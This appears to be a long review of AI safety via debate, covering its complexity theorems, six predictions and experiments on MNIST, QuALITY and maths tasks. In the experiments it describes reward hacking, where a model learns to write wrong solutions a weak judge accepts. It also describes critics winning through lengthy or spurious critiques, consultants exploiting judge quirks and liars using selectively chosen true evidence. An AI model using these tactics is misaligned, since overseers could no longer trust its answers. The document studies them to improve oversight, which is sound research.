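The second debater is most valuable when it knows where the error is. This knowledge matters less when the argument is stable. In the random-checking protocol of Li and colleagues, for example, the honest second debater, Bob, only measures how sensitive the conclusion is and picks a subclaim at random. A trusted program could do both if the calculation is feasible.

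In theory, debate has its clearest advantage over a single adviser on fragile questions that rest on more human judgements than the judge can check. Arguments that an AI system devises itself often have this form, because a single wrong step makes "every step is correct" false. The single-prover protocols also require the judge to have a description of the computation beforehand, and *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open what to do when people don't know how to perform the task. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice can propose the plan herself, and Bob can attack any step of it.

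The advantage depends on people agreeing about the disputed step. If their answers vary, a dispute in doubly-efficient debate takes on the order of K² human judgements, where K is the contract's sensitivity to small errors. Here K is about 1,000, so a dispute takes about a million judgements, whereas reading every clause once takes 1,000.

Obfuscated arguments are also most dangerous on fragile questions. Bob can find the bad clause because he can read all 1,000. If an argument were too long for him to check, he might know no better than the judge where the error was, and the newer debate protocols would reject the argument anyway because of its high fractional block sensitivity. Debate therefore has the greatest advantage when an argument is too long for the judge to check but short enough for the honest debater to check in full.

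## What do the theorems predict for real tasks?

The theorems about debate don't cover reading comprehension, physics exams or language models. To apply them to such tasks, we have to assume that real judges and debaters resemble the ones in the proofs in some particular respect. Each of the six predictions in this section combines a theorem with an assumption of this kind, so an experiment that contradicts a prediction is evidence against the assumption, not the theorem.

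### Why the theorems give no accuracy figures

When its conditions hold, a debate theorem guarantees that the judge reaches the right verdict on every question, either always or with a fixed probability such as 60%. The judge may still be highly accurate when the conditions fail, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. For instance, a judge with a few blind spots would be fooled by a dishonest debater that could always find them, but might do very well against ordinary language models that never do.

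Experiments also report averages over a particular set of questions. If a judge can answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly alone, debate can raise accuracy by at most ten percentage points. The number of hard questions in a dataset depends on who compiled it, and a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in most cases that people encounter.

The theorems are also asymptotic. They describe how the judge's work grows as questions get longer, and they mostly ignore constant factors. For a question of fixed length, those factors can determine whether debate is worth using, as with the 20 million human judgements in doubly-efficient debate.

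The theorems can still suggest which of two otherwise similar tasks should benefit more from debate, and whether accuracy should rise or fall when one property of a task changes.

### Prediction 1: the judge must be better at steps than at whole questions

Debate should beat direct judging only where the judge often fails on the whole question but is reliable on a single step. For example, the judge in the PSPACE theorem could never count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, but it can check without error whether any one number is prime. Applying the theorem to real tasks also assumes that real questions are hard for the judge because they involve a lot of work, not because every step requires an ability the judge lacks.

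Suppose a judge gets 70% of whole questions right. Debate could help a lot if the judge is right about 95% of the steps that end up in dispute, but there is little reason to expect a gain if that figure is also 70%. A dishonest debater will steer the debate toward the steps the judge finds hardest, so the judge's accuracy on randomly chosen steps overstates how well the judge will do on the disputed ones.

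Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The dispute narrows to whether one statement follows from three others that both debaters accept. The judge may be able to see that it follows without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy and ask whether a debater could sneak in a statement that only looks logical.

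### Prediction 2: an opponent matters where there are objections to survive

Debate should beat consultancy when the right answer depends on surviving objections, but not when the judge can settle the question by checking a certificate. In the theory, one statement from one adviser is enough for problems in NP, but problems higher in the polynomial hierarchy need replies. Applying this to language models assumes that an opponent will raise objections a lone adviser would leave out, and that the judge will distrust an adviser who should have a certificate but doesn't show it.

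Real judges may be more trusting than the judges in the theorems. If an adviser claims to have solved a sudoku and the judge doesn't ask for the completed grid, an opponent can help just by pointing out that it is missing. If debate helped on such a task, that would show that the judge was too trusting, which is useful to know but is not evidence that the task needed a debate.

### Prediction 3: the last dispute needs evidence that nobody can fake

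In every protocol so far, the judge makes the final check, for example by testing whether 51 is prime or asking an expert about one study. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin, because the judge couldn't check either claim.

The added assumption is that a quotation can serve as the oracle if software has checked it against the source, and that a program can if the judge can run it. The judge may not have to check much. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, leave lies about individual facts out of their model because an opponent can point them out, and a judge who can check even one fact can then punish the liar. If debaters can invent quotations that their opponents can't disprove, debate should help less or not at all.

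### Prediction 4: the advantage grows with length

Debate's advantage over direct judging should grow with the length of the solution if the steps stay equally difficult. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the judge needs to read only about ten more bits when the circuit is a thousand times larger.

A judge working alone has to check every step. If the judge is right about each step 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of checking 10 steps without a mistake is 90%, and for 100 steps it is 37%. In a debate, the judge only has to be right about the step in dispute.

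This assumes that the debaters can still find the faulty step in a long solution. The debaters in the theorems always can, but a language model may fail to once the solution runs past a few hundred lines. In an experiment, debate's advantage might therefore rise with the length of the solution up to some point and then fall.

### Prediction 5: fragile arguments with flaws that nobody can find

Debate should fail when the conclusion depends on every step and the honest debater cannot find the flaw, as in an obfuscated argument. The first condition alone is not a problem. If a conclusion about a contract depends on every clause, for example, the honest debater can still find the bad one.

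Redundant evidence should help, because random checks like those of Li and colleagues can then expose a lie even if Bob doesn't know where it is.

This assumes that language models will produce arguments whose flaws equally capable models can't find. In an ordinary debate, liars would sometimes win with such arguments. Under the newer protocols that limit sensitivity, the honest debater would also lose when the only available argument was fragile.

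### Prediction 6: better play by both sides should raise accuracy

The prediction that accuracy improves with the debaters' skill has the weakest theoretical support. The theorems describe the result of best play, but they don't guarantee that accuracy improves steadily as the debaters approach it. The prediction also requires assuming that skill helps a debater who defends the truth more than one who defends a lie.

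Both debaters have to improve. Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute, which is one reason to train a single model against itself. Kovařík and Carey add that a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose, as losing Go players do, hoping that something goes wrong for the other side. Stronger debaters are also more likely to find any blind spots the judge has, so on tasks where the judge is unreliable about single steps, accuracy could fall as the debaters improve.

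### True facts can still mislead

Even if every quotation is genuine, the debaters choose which ones to show. Kovařík and Carey study this kind of selection in a model they call feature debate. The world consists of a long list of features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know all the features. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing features, N each. The judge starts with accurate background probabilities and updates them correctly. It then rewards each debater according to how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is.

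If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on at most N, the true answer wins because either debater can reveal all the features that matter. If the answer depends on one more feature, the error can be as large as possible.

Suppose two debaters argue about whether an application will succeed. It succeeds only if ten conditions hold. All ten do, but the judge initially gives each an independent 50% chance. Each debater may reveal three facts. The honest debater shows that three conditions hold, and the liar reveals irrelevant facts. Seven conditions remain unknown, so the judge gives the application a 1 in 128 chance of success, even though it will succeed. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs much more evidence than the other.

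In another of their examples, the judge must decide whether the number of true conditions is odd. The judge's belief stays at 50% until the judge learns whether the last condition is true. A liar can also use up the honest debater's turns with distractions, such as a serious-sounding problem whose fix takes several turns to explain.

The unfair example fails partly because the judge ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal. A shrewder judge would notice that the liar could have won by showing one failed condition and didn't. The example also fails because the debaters can't make general claims. If the honest debater could list the status of all ten conditions and the opponent had to dispute one, as in the gate-checking game, both questions would be easy. Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims, which commit a debater to something an opponent can refute, are critical to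 debate's success.

Their model gives better results when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose that ten passages in a story suggest that the narrator forgives his father, four suggest that he doesn't, and each passage doubles the odds for its side. A judge who starts at even odds and reads the whole text should favor forgiveness by 64 to 1. If each debater may show only three passages, the passages cancel out and the judge stays at even odds. With six each, the liar runs out of passages after four, and the judge reaches 4 to 1. With ten each, the judge reaches the correct 64 to 1. The error depends on the difference between the evidence that each side leaves out, so a short debate is enough when the strongest passages support the same conclusion as the rest.

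### Five tasks

When one quotation settles a reading question, such as what year a character was born, that quotation is a certificate. A judge who hasn't seen the text should gain a lot from debate and nearly as much from a consultant, provided the judge insists on a quotation. An opponent is still useful if the quotation is misleading out of context.

A question about a whole story's meaning has no such quotation. A lone adviser can show only the passages that suit one reading, so an opponent should help. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarize the evidence and the other challenge any part of it. They say this works perfectly when the considerations add up, as the passages about the father did, but that it may not work in general. In many stories, the considerations don't add up this way because the last page changes what the earlier passages mean.

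A long calculation looks like the best case for debate. The result depends on every line, but an honest debater can find an incorrect line by redoing the work, and the judge has to check only that line. A consultant could supply the full working, but it serves as a certificate only if the judge has time to read it. Debate's advantage over consultancy should therefore also grow with the length of the calculation.

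"This program has no bug" is an asymmetric claim. If it is false, one failing input refutes it, and the judge can check this by running the program, provided the correct output is clear. If it is true, there may be no short proof, and the judge has to rely on the opponent's failure to find a bug. Suppose half of all programs have a bug. If the opponent finds 90% of the existing bugs, a program that survives has a 91% chance of being correct. If the opponent finds only half of them, the chance is 67%. Most of the judge's errors should therefore be on buggy programs that the opponent failed to break.

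Judging a research question, such as whether caffeine improves learning, combines several of these difficulties. Some parts are calculations, others are matters of opinion, and the evidence may be redundant at one level and fragile at the next.

| Task | Expected gain over direct judging | Expected gain over consultancy | Likeliest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading question that one quotation settles, text hidden from the judge | Large | Small | A genuine quotation that misleads out of context |
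| Meaning of a whole story, text hidden | Moderate | Moderate | Too few turns to show the balance of the evidence |
| Long calculation | Grows with length | Grows once the working is too long for the judge to read | The judge can't check a line, or the debaters lose track |
| "This program has no bug" | Large if the opponent can find the bugs | Large when the adviser defends a buggy program | A bug that neither debater finds |
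| Research judgement | Uncertain | Uncertain | Disputed subtasks and evidence with shared errors |

These entries are rough rankings, and the words "large" and "small" don't stand for particular numbers of percentage points.

### What if the parts are as hard to judge as the whole?

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that debate will help much with research. It discusses plans to have AI systems do AI safety research, and distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photo contains a bus, but their judgement is systematically wrong on others.

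Splitting a fuzzy research question into parts may leave parts that are also fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether a different model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. No calculation settles that, and an expert who misjudges it may approve an unsafe system. Bowkis and colleagues still consider splitting useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they call it an open question how often this is true of alignment research.

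This objection limits how much we can expect debate to help with research under prediction 1. If experts are right about 60% of whole questions and 75% of the disputed parts, debate might raise their accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points. That would be valuable, but 75% is far from the near-certainty in the theorems, and a liar who steered the debate toward the parts that experts judge worst would reduce the gain.

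Bowkis and colleagues' other objection is about recombining the parts. Suppose that ten papers support a conclusion, each has a 20% chance of being wrong, and at least six must be right for the conclusion to hold. If the errors are independent, the conclusion has about a 3% chance of failing. If all ten papers rely on the same doubtful assumption, so that they are all right or all wrong together, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols don't deal with such shared errors satisfactorily.

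Prover-estimator debate does allow for correlated errors, since its stability condition has to hold however the errors are related, but this makes its guarantee weak. For these ten papers, the condition ensures only that the conclusion has at most a 40% chance of being wrong, because five papers might fail together 40% of the time. To guarantee a lower chance, the judge would have to know how the papers' errors are related, which is itself a fuzzy question.

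### What a fair test needs

A physics exam differs from a short story in subject, length, what the judge already knows, and whether the debaters can quote anything. If debate helps with one and not the other, any of these could be the reason. A fair test of a prediction should change one property and keep the judge, the debaters and the rules the same. To test length, experimenters could use calculations of 10, 30 and 100 lines with the same operations in each line. To test redundancy, they could support the same conclusion with several independent pieces of evidence in one version of a task and a single chain of steps in the other.

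Experimenters should also measure the added assumptions directly, by testing the judge on single steps without a debate and by planting errors and counting how often a debater finds them. Without these measurements, they can't tell whether a poor result means that the prediction was wrong or that its assumptions didn't hold.

The theorems concern best play, so the debaters have to play well against the judge being used. Experimenters can train the debaters on the judge's verdicts or use search, in which a debater tries many possible statements and picks the one most likely to win. The judge should stay fixed during this process. Irving and colleagues think it is a particularly bad test to train the judge together with the debaters, because that requires the right answers, and debate is supposed to work without them.

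*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* calls open consultancy, in which a lone adviser chooses which side to argue, the cleaner baseline for comparison with debate.

Two easy checks can reveal a debate that isn't working. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If every new statement still reverses that opinion near the end, something is wrong. Kovařík and Carey suggest changing who speaks last. If the judge would end at 30% in one order and 70% in the other, a debater's optimal answer can be at least 20 points from the truth. Passing this second check proves little, however. In the example with ten conditions, the judge ends at 1 in 128 whoever speaks last.

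Hiding a text from the judge is a good way to test the predictions about quotations and objections, but a poor way to test those about long or fragile reasoning, because the question might be easy for a judge who could read the text. For research judgements, Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that only specialists can judge, or research problems that were solved after the model's training cutoff.

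## Do better-playing debaters lead the judge closer to the truth?

Search and training can both bring debaters closer to best play. Either one tests whether honesty wins when both sides play well, but training also tests whether a learning system finds the winning strategy and keeps it.

Irving and colleagues describe how training could fail even if honesty wins at equilibrium. Debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that lies.

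### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The 2018 paper used search to play a debate game on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Both debaters see the image, but the judge doesn't. One debater always names the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they take turns revealing one nonzero pixel (part of the pen stroke) until the judge has seen four or six. The judge is a small neural network trained beforehand to recognize digits from randomly chosen pixels. The debater whose digit it scores higher wins.

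The game copies each revealed pixel's position and brightness from the image, so a debater can mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. For example, if the image is a 4, a liar who claims it is a 9 can reveal the parts that the two digits share.

The debaters chose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search behind Go programs, and were not trained. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations, used the judge to pick the winner of each, and focused increasingly on the promising ones. It then made the move it had tried most often. A digit with 100 nonzero pixels allows about 860 billion sequences of six moves, so the play was strong but not perfect. The search used the actual judge, so neither debater had to predict its verdicts.

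| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the third column, the liar wins if the judge ends up favoring any wrong digit. In the last column, Irving and colleagues ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the honest debater had to win them all. With four pixels, debate adds 11.5 percentage points without commitment and 37 with it, so commitment accounts for most of the gain. Speaking second also helped the honest debater a little. With six pixels and commitment, it won 90.4% of the time moving second and 87.4% moving first.

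The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to their rule that debaters can reveal only nonzero pixels. The honest debater could have refuted the 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rule did not allow it. The liar won these games because the honest side couldn't show the evidence it needed, as prediction 3 would lead us to expect.

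The experiment shows that the honest debater can win when both sides play well, even if the judge is poor. It is weaker evidence for prediction 6, because the debaters' strength never varied. Debate was also compared with random pixels, and a single adviser choosing pixels might have done as well as the debaters.

### From random to perfect play

A more recent version of the pixel game adds both missing comparisons. It divides each image into 36 cells and reveals four. There are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells, so a computer can work out perfect play against the judge. The experimenters weaken a debater by having it pick at random from its k best moves, so it plays perfectly when k = 1 and randomly when k is at its largest. In consultancy, a single adviser chooses all four cells.

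The first debater names a class, such as "4" or "shirt", and its opponent only tries to lower the judge's score for that class. The experimenters measured how often the named class was right and how often the judge was right. The first measure matters more in practice because, after training, users would take the first debater's answer without holding the debate. The table gives this measure for four of the six image sets. "Whitened" images have been altered to remove simple statistical differences between the classes.

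| Images | Random play | Perfect consultant | Perfect debaters, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Small color photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |

Random play does surprisingly well because the adviser names the class the judge would favor on average over all possible reveals. This averages out the judge's mistakes. On a single random reveal, the same judge classifies only 60.6% of the digits correctly.

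A consultant gives worse answers as it becomes more skilled, because it finds rare sets of cells that fool the judge. Debate prevents most of this decline, and at full strength it beats consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points across the six image sets. But the debaters' answers hardly improve as they go from random to perfect play, and on some sets they get slightly worse. This does not match prediction 6.

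The judge's own accuracy rises with the debaters' skill. On digits it rises from 60.6% with random debaters to almost 90% with perfect ones. It also rises on the other five sets, though by only a point or two on the whitened photographs. So whether the experiment supports prediction 6 depends on whether we care about the judge's verdicts or about the answers that debate would train a system to give.

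The experimenters had trained the judge in these games only on random reveals and then kept it fixed. When they instead trained a judge on the reveals that each protocol produced, debate lost its advantage. On digits, a judge that also saw the claimed answer was right 94.4% of the time with a consultant and between 88% and 94% with debaters, depending on the rules. The judge had learned mostly to believe the adviser, while penalizing lies that the revealed cells contradicted. Four-turn debates did worse than two-turn ones in nearly every case, and the experimenters have no clear explanation.

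They conclude that the opponent mainly stopped the adviser from exploiting the judge's quirks and did not extend the range of questions the judge could decide, as the complexity results describe. That seems right for this game, but an opponent had little to do in it. If a helpful adviser picks the best four cells, the original judge can recognize 99.2% of digits, so the right answer nearly always has something like a certificate. Under Prediction 2, an opponent should add little in such a task once the judge knows how to treat the evidence. Testing whether an opponent can extend the judge's range would require questions that four cells can't settle.

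### Training debaters by self-play

Debaters cannot search every possible move when each move is a paragraph. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of each story that the debaters quoted. An earlier attempt by Radhakrishnan (2023) to train debaters for oversight had not significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

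Arnesen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated a copy of itself, writing two alternative speeches at each of its turns. The debate continued from both, and the judge's final confidence showed which speech had worked better. Training made the model more likely to produce the more successful speech. They repeated this twice, adding 7,512 pairs of speeches each time. They rewarded the debaters only for winning, not for making the judge accurate.

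The trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions from the same training run, while the version that had only imitated transcripts won 31%. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters. A consultant also became more convincing after similar training. The judge accepted its answer about half the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

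This directly supports prediction 6, although the improvement is small and the theory may not explain it. In the theory, lies lose because the opponent refutes them. To test how much refutation mattered, Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge speeches from two consultants side by side, each arguing for a different answer without seeing the other's speech. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% with debates and 68% with a single consultant. Debates with one turn each, which left no chance for refutation, also worked as well as debates with two.

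So most of the benefit came from seeing a case for both answers. Competition also seems to have taught the debaters better habits. The fully trained debater quoted almost twice as much text as the version trained only by imitation. The consultant came to repeat itself, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' win rates with the judge they trained against had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained against. For the consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

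### A critic that wins by writing more

Kenton, who led the 2024 comparison of debate with consultancy, later ran a larger training experiment with Janzer and colleagues. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticizes it, and a weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice and Bob are the same model, one in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge is the smaller Flash Lite. The experimenters use the true answers to measure the results, but training uses only the judge's verdicts.

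When they instead trained Alice alone on the judge's verdicts, she soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before, and Alice kept her peak accuracy for many more training steps.

The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% on new problems compared with 72.6% without Bob. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training. When they weakened the judge further, the judge was hacked sooner, but letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism made up for this.

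Prediction 6 held up less well when Bob's critiques had no length limit. The judge favored long critiques, so in preliminary runs Bob's grew longer until he won on almost every problem, including those that Alice had solved correctly. The experimenters had to penalize critiques that exceeded a set limit, which was at most 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the rules restrain them. But the limit also penalizes some valid critiques, since some errors in mathematics take more than 150 words to explain.

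In the theory, even a liar with unlimited computing power can't beat an honest debater. Bob didn't need unlimited power, because he found a weakness in the judge that had nothing to do with whether he was right, and training rewarded him for using it. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues published a similar experiment around the same time, in which Alice also became more accurate while Bob learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticism. Instead of training the model, Gould and colleagues had it choose the best of several attempts. They found that adding a critic helped, but optimizing the critic added little.

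One proposed defense is to use several judges with different weaknesses. Carro and colleagues tested this with groups of three to seven judges. The accuracy of AI judges did not significantly improve under any method of combining them, even as the groups grew. Weighted voting did help groups of people, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after. The debaters weren't trained against the judges, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixed panel would be harder to hack.

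### What happens when the debaters outgrow the judge?

Self-play keeps the debaters equal to each other, but the gap between them and the judge can keep growing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how oversight depends on that gap. Its most quoted figure for debate is that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, when the overseen system is 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability.

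The points are from Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which a player 400 points ahead is expected to win ten games out of eleven. Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They had 13 models serve as both judges and debaters on 20 questions from each of four datasets, and rated each model separately in each role. The two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge had to pick the correct answer.

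The debates did not show stronger debaters overpowering judges. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, the debaters' rating stayed flat as their general ability increased, while the judges' rating rose with their own. Results were similar on a reading dataset and a logic dataset. On the fourth dataset, BoolQ, both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues regard these results as promising because they suggest that a model specialized in oversight could withstand very persuasive debaters.

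The 51.7% comes from extending the fitted lines. The strongest and weakest of the 13 models are only 274 points apart, so no pair in the experiment had a gap of 400. The debaters' line is flat, so widening the gap lowers the predicted success only by making the judge weaker. The estimate also allows for oversight in stages, in which each model that passes inspection helps inspect a stronger one and every stage must succeed.

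None of this contradicts the theorems, which don't cover a judge who makes mistakes on the final step. The low figure could mean that the weakest judges fail on single steps, which would violate the assumption behind prediction 1. But Engels and colleagues only prompted their debaters, so poor play could also explain it. They did not test judges on single steps, so their study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

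The flat line counts mildly against prediction 6. If skill helped the truth more than it helped lies, stronger pairs of debaters would have made the judge right more often, and their rating as the judge's opponents would have fallen. The flat line suggests that skill helped both about equally. This doesn't refute the prediction, because each dataset had only 20 questions and the debaters hadn't trained against the judge.

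### Training on the prover-estimator game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play prover-estimator debate and concluded that the incentives in the protocol's proof don't reliably turn into behavior that models can learn.

The experiments used questions from QuALITY and Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The prover (Alice) defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims, and the estimator (Bob) estimates how likely each one is to be true. When a debate reaches a simple enough claim, a stronger commercial model replaces the human judge, checks the claim several times and takes the majority result.

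Guan and Hou measured the estimator's training by its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). An estimator that always answered 50% would score 0.25, and a perfect one would score 0. For the prover, they tracked its reward and how far its behavior had moved from the original model's.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's score fluctuated throughout training, and the prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. In a sample debate by the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely relevant to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it had access to the whole story.

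The paper's abstract describes this as agents converging to "degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator or make the debate uninformative. But the distance between the smallest prover and its original version stayed almost flat. Its strategy had hardly changed, so it could not have exploited the estimator very systematically.

The limitations that Guan and Hou list make it hard to accept their claim that the failure is structural and not merely a result of the models' size. They updated the prover once every five rounds of training, so the 100 rounds planned for the smallest model allowed only 20 updates. The largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds. They kept the debates shallow to save computation and built no test with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test the problem that the protocol is meant to solve. They also describe two simpler systems for comparison,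 but report no final accuracy for them or for the trained debaters.

Guan and Hou's training also differs from the game in the proof, where the estimator tries to reduce the prover's winnings. They trained their estimator directly on the stronger model's verdicts about subclaims, as one would train an ordinary forecaster. Its failure to become accurate therefore shows that small models struggle to learn such forecasts from noisy verdicts on muddled subclaims. It is weak evidence about whether the game's rewards would teach honesty.

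A one-billion-parameter model reading a story of several thousand words probably can't carry out the honest prover's strategy. No reward will make a model adopt a strategy beyond its ability, but the equilibrium among more capable players can still be honest.

As a next step, Guan and Hou propose training in stages. They would first use subclaims whose truth a program can check, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then let the prover learn against it. If the prover still failed to learn with a good estimator and clean rewards, that would be much stronger evidence of a gap between the equilibrium and what training can reach.

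## Does debate help when debaters can quote evidence the judge has not seen?

In most of the experiments where debate clearly helped, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and they could show the judge short quotations from it. This design tests prediction 2, that an opponent matters where the right answer has to survive objections, and prediction 3, that debate needs evidence nobody can fake.

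### A long story and a few quotations

The stories come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts that are mostly science fiction and about 5,000 words long. In testing, some readers had 45 seconds with the text and others had unlimited time. Debate researchers mostly use the hard questions, which most readers got wrong in 45 seconds but readers with unlimited time got right. Each question has four answers, and the experimenters keep the correct one and a wrong one that readers found tempting. Fiction works well here because a judge can't know the plot in advance.

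The debaters mark their quotations, and software searches the story for the quoted words. If it finds an exact match, it labels the quotation verified. The experimenters tell the judge to trust only verified quotations.

In the debates of Michael and colleagues, the average story had 27,700 characters and each debater could quote 250 of them per turn, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of the story. This resembles the theory's case of an input too long for the judge to read, where the judge looks up only a few bits. The debaters choose which parts the judge sees but can't alter the text. The resemblance is imperfect because a genuine quotation can still mislead out of context.

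### Arguments didn't help judges who could open the story

The first experiments only partly hid the story from the judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 professional writers to argue for one answer each, in at most 500 characters, and to pick up to three excerpts in support. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and five times as much if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the whole story, and three of them judged each question. Some also saw the excerpts, and some saw both the excerpts and the arguments.

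On the questions with the best-attested wrong answers, about half the total, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts added, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. So the excerpts helped, and adding arguments to them gave no further benefit. The experiment had no consultancy condition.

The writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need rebuttals. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, tested this. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending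 the wrong answer uses a genuine quotation, "like rabbits in a snare!", to show that the ship is a trap. The other writer replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship's assurance that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

This time 16 judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. When they answered, they were right 77.7% of the time after reading arguments and rebuttals, and 81.0% with only the excerpts. When the experimenters raised the penalty for wrong answers, accuracy was 83.0% both with and without the arguments. The arguments had no statistically significant effect.

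These null results are about the effect of arguments. They give little reason to doubt that quoted evidence helps, because the main baseline in both studies already included the passages that the opposing writers had chosen. The judges could also look in the story for anything missing.

### Hiding the whole story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, and could also ask questions. Human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for human consultancies.

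The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues started the consultancies four months after the debates, so the two groups are not perfectly matched. They did not test judges working alone, but in 91% of the debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so unaided accuracy must have been close to 50%.

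Consultancy looks worse when measured by judges' scores than by their accuracy. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. The average was −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies. Judges in consultancies were right more often than chance, but they were so confident when wrong that their average score was lower than the −1 they would have received for answering "50%" at once.

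When GPT-4 played the experts, having an opponent made no clear difference to judges' accuracy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it defended one alone, judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human consultants. It also made poor use of evidence in debates. The two GPT-4 debaters together quoted 127 new characters per round out of the 500 they were allowed, compared with 362 for people, and a third of what GPT-4 quoted was repetition.

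*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) used Claude 2 as both debater and judge. Each debater made one statement without seeing the other's, with no limit on quotations. On 500 test questions, the judge was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for direct judging. After training on the correct answers, the judge reached 77.7%, while a judge trained the same way without debates stayed at 67.0%. This experiment also had no consultancy condition. Training made the debaters more convincing, but the judge's accuracy showed no strong trend with debater strength, so the experiment did not confirm prediction 6.

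### More persuasive debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues did find such a trend in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. Each drafted 16 versions of every argument, and another copy picked the most persuasive. Like the judge, that copy had not read the story. Debates lasted three rounds, with about 100 words per turn. Consultants could write twice as much, so that both kinds of transcript had the same maximum length.

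GPT-4-Turbo was right 48% of the time when judging directly, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. A judge who could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Twenty-one human judges made 953 judgements about 47 questions, and were right 78% of the time with consultancy and 88% with debate. People who saw no transcript were right 60% of the time, though on a different set of questions.

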